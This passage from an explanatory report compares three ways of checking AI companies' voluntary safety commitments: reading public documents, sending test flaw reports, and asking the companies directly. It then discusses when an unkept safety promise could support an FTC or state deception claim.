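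Now suppose that 80 of the 100 companies pay a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, and 76 of them advertise it. Of the 24 companies that score zero, only 4, or 17 percent, pay a bounty, so a zero is much stronger evidence that a company doesn't pay one. Because a bounty that nobody has heard of is nearly useless, the researchers found it especially surprising that eight of the 16 companies in the study scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

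A zero comes close to proving a broken promise only for the commitment to report publicly, because that promise was to publish. On the seven indicators for this commitment, Anthropic scored seven, Amazon six and OpenAI five. OpenAI had listed prohibited uses of its models but not appropriate ones, and it had described safety problems without giving a comprehensive account of the models' limitations. People could still disagree about what counts as comprehensive, but anyone can check the published documents.

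A company might also argue that a commitment didn't apply to its flagship model, which is the one Wang and colleagues scored. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's best model at the time.

The vaguest promises are hard to score even when evidence exists. Companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. Meta earned the point on children for working with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. Wang and colleagues gave every company credit for any constructive step, even if its other conduct worked against the commitment, but they doubt that commitments this broad mean much.

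A score of 1 can also be wrong, since it usually rests on the company's own account. OpenAI's 83.3 percent means the researchers accepted its public evidence on 25 of 30 points. They didn't inspect its servers to see whether the access controls worked.

### What the average hides

Because every indicator counts equally, a company can make up for having no protection against theft of its model weights by offering a training course. Meta and Amazon both scored 66.7 percent, but Amazon earned a point for protecting its weights and Meta earned none.

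OpenAI's first place also depends on which promises count. Anthropic scored zero on the three indicators for society's greatest challenges, while OpenAI earned two points, one for helping cancer patients get treatment sooner and one for free AI courses for teachers. Without them, Anthropic would lead with 24 out of 27 (88.9 percent), and OpenAI would have 23 (85.2 percent). Someone who cares mainly about dangerous models might reasonably prefer that ranking.

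Splitting a commitment into indicators can also misstate what the company promised. To encourage reports of flaws, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes, *or* to include AI systems in an existing bounty program. The scoring has a separate indicator for each option. Adobe, Amazon and Meta had included AI systems in existing programs, so each scored 50 percent, although on a plain reading they had kept the promise. The average for this commitment across all companies was 34.4 percent. If either option had been enough, half the companies would have passed.

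The 92.2 percent average for marking AI-generated sound and images is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate either, yet received all four points. Among the other companies, the average was 83.9 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Scale AI got 4 of its 11 points because it made no such models. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 36.7 to 26.9 percent.

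Every company would fail a strict true-false test that required it to satisfy all 30 indicators. Such a test would not distinguish OpenAI from Apple, so it would be even less useful than the average. The most informative part of the study is the table of individual scores, each with a reason and a source, because readers who disagree with a score can change it and recalculate.

### Sending test reports

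In February 2024, an independent researcher checked whether companies had kept their promises to the American and British governments about reporting flaws. The researcher read each company's stated process and also sent in test reports to see whether it worked.

Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. A company could have scored 17 just by listing an email address and answering messages. The low-scoring companies seem to have been able to do this, since the researcher found an email address for every company's press office within minutes.

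These results differ sharply from those of Wang and colleagues, who gave Nvidia zero out of two for encouraging reports and OpenAI full marks. Both sets of results can be right, because Wang and colleagues looked for rewards, while the researcher looked for a working channel. Nvidia could have answered reports promptly without paying for them. The companies may also have changed their practices between February and December.

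Sending a company test reports can reveal that its documented process fails in use, which reading about the process would not show. It can also show that a company handles reports well even if it has published little about how. But the method suits only promises that involve the public. An outsider can't, for example, check an insider threat program by trying to steal a model. A few messages are also a small sample, and a company that answers 80 percent of reports will still ignore a single test message one time in five.

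### Asking the companies

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. It also contained eight commitments, such as detecting this content and educating the public about it. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed how well the companies had kept them.

The companies had three chances to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited updates for September, and the Brennan Center asked them directly in December. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85 percent gave the senator some information, but only 12 of the 27 replied to the Center. Companies seem to answer more readily when a powerful politician asks, so a low response rate doesn't mean they have nothing to report.

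The reviewers accepted the companies' claims as true and judged only how specific and complete they were, so ratings depended heavily on wording. For example, Google's update for the website mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, and the reviewers rated its commitment to educate the public partly met. Its letter to Senator Warner described election information panels and €25 million for media literacy, and they gave it the top rating, "commitment met per self-report". For the overall results, the reviewers used each company's best rating on each commitment.

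The lowest rating covered both commitments not met and commitments with no information, so it doesn't prove that a company did nothing. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains the method and reports that 65.5 percent of these ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report. The other 34.5 percent were for commitments that a company had left out of its report. Anthropic, for instance, covered seven of the eight commitments in its letter to the senator and got this rating for the eighth, on public education.

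Silence is still somewhat more informative here than in the White House study, since most of the companies had been asked directly and chose not to answer. The reviewers also handled irrelevant commitments better, marking them "not applicable" instead of awarding points for them. For example, they didn't expect Arm, which designs computer processors, to have rules about deceptive content.

| Method | What it can establish | How a company can wrongly pass | How a company can wrongly fail |
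|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | What a company has put on record about many promises | It describes a practice that it doesn't follow | It keeps a real practice private |
| Sending test reports | Whether a public channel works | It answers the message but never fixes the flaw | It misses one message |
| Asking the company | What it claims to have done when asked directly | It exaggerates | It doesn't reply |

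An evaluator could combine the three methods by reading the documents, asking about the gaps and testing whatever the public can use. Even then, someone would have to go inside the company to check for an insider threat program. The Brennan Center proposes that companies pay into a shared fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors.

### From an unkept promise to a deception claim

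Investigators can also use American consumer-protection law against false statements about safety, even where a promise is voluntary. In September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had issued subpoenas. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer-protection law and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

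On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. California's lawsuit in November also alleges deceptive safety claims.

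OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July break-in at Hugging Face. No court has decided whether OpenAI's safety statements were deceptive, and none of the reported claims relies on the White House commitments.

A deception claim requires more than an unkept promise. Under its long-standing test, the FTC has to show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. Some state laws do require proof of knowledge or intent, at least for certain penalties.

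A company could promise an insider threat program in 2023, run into delays and still lack one a year later without deceiving anyone. To show deception, an investigator would need evidence that the promise was misleading when the company made it, perhaps because nobody there planned to keep it, or that the company later implied the program existed. The table compares four statements a company without the program might make to its business customers.

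| Statement | Basis for a deception claim | Likely score under Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| "We will set up an insider threat program" | Weak, unless the company had no real plan to do so | 0 |
| "Our insider threat program covers all our models" | Strong, if the claim matters to customers | 1 |
| "We take security seriously" | Weak, because it is too vague to be false | 0 |
| Nothing | Weak, unless the silence makes another statement misleading | 0 |

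The only statement that earns a point is also the one most likely to get the company into legal trouble. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what companies had disclosed and could not check whether a disclosure was true, so this isn't a mistake in the scoring. An agency with subpoena power can ask for the program's budget, staff list and records, so it can distinguish a company that keeps a real program private from one that has none.

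The states' claim about "adequate" testing is harder to decide than this example, because people can disagree about how much testing is adequate. The states will probably have to identify particular statements, show what testing OpenAI had done when it made them, and explain why any difference between the statements and the testing mattered to users. Evidence that ChatGPT harmed someone could support their other claims, but it wouldn't prove that OpenAI had misled anyone about its tests. The version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August may make the product safer, but it doesn't change whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true.

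Like SB 53, deception law on its own can encourage a cautious company to stay vague or say nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they had done to meet each part. If future commitments required that report, a company that published nothing would be breaking its commitment, and anyone could verify that.
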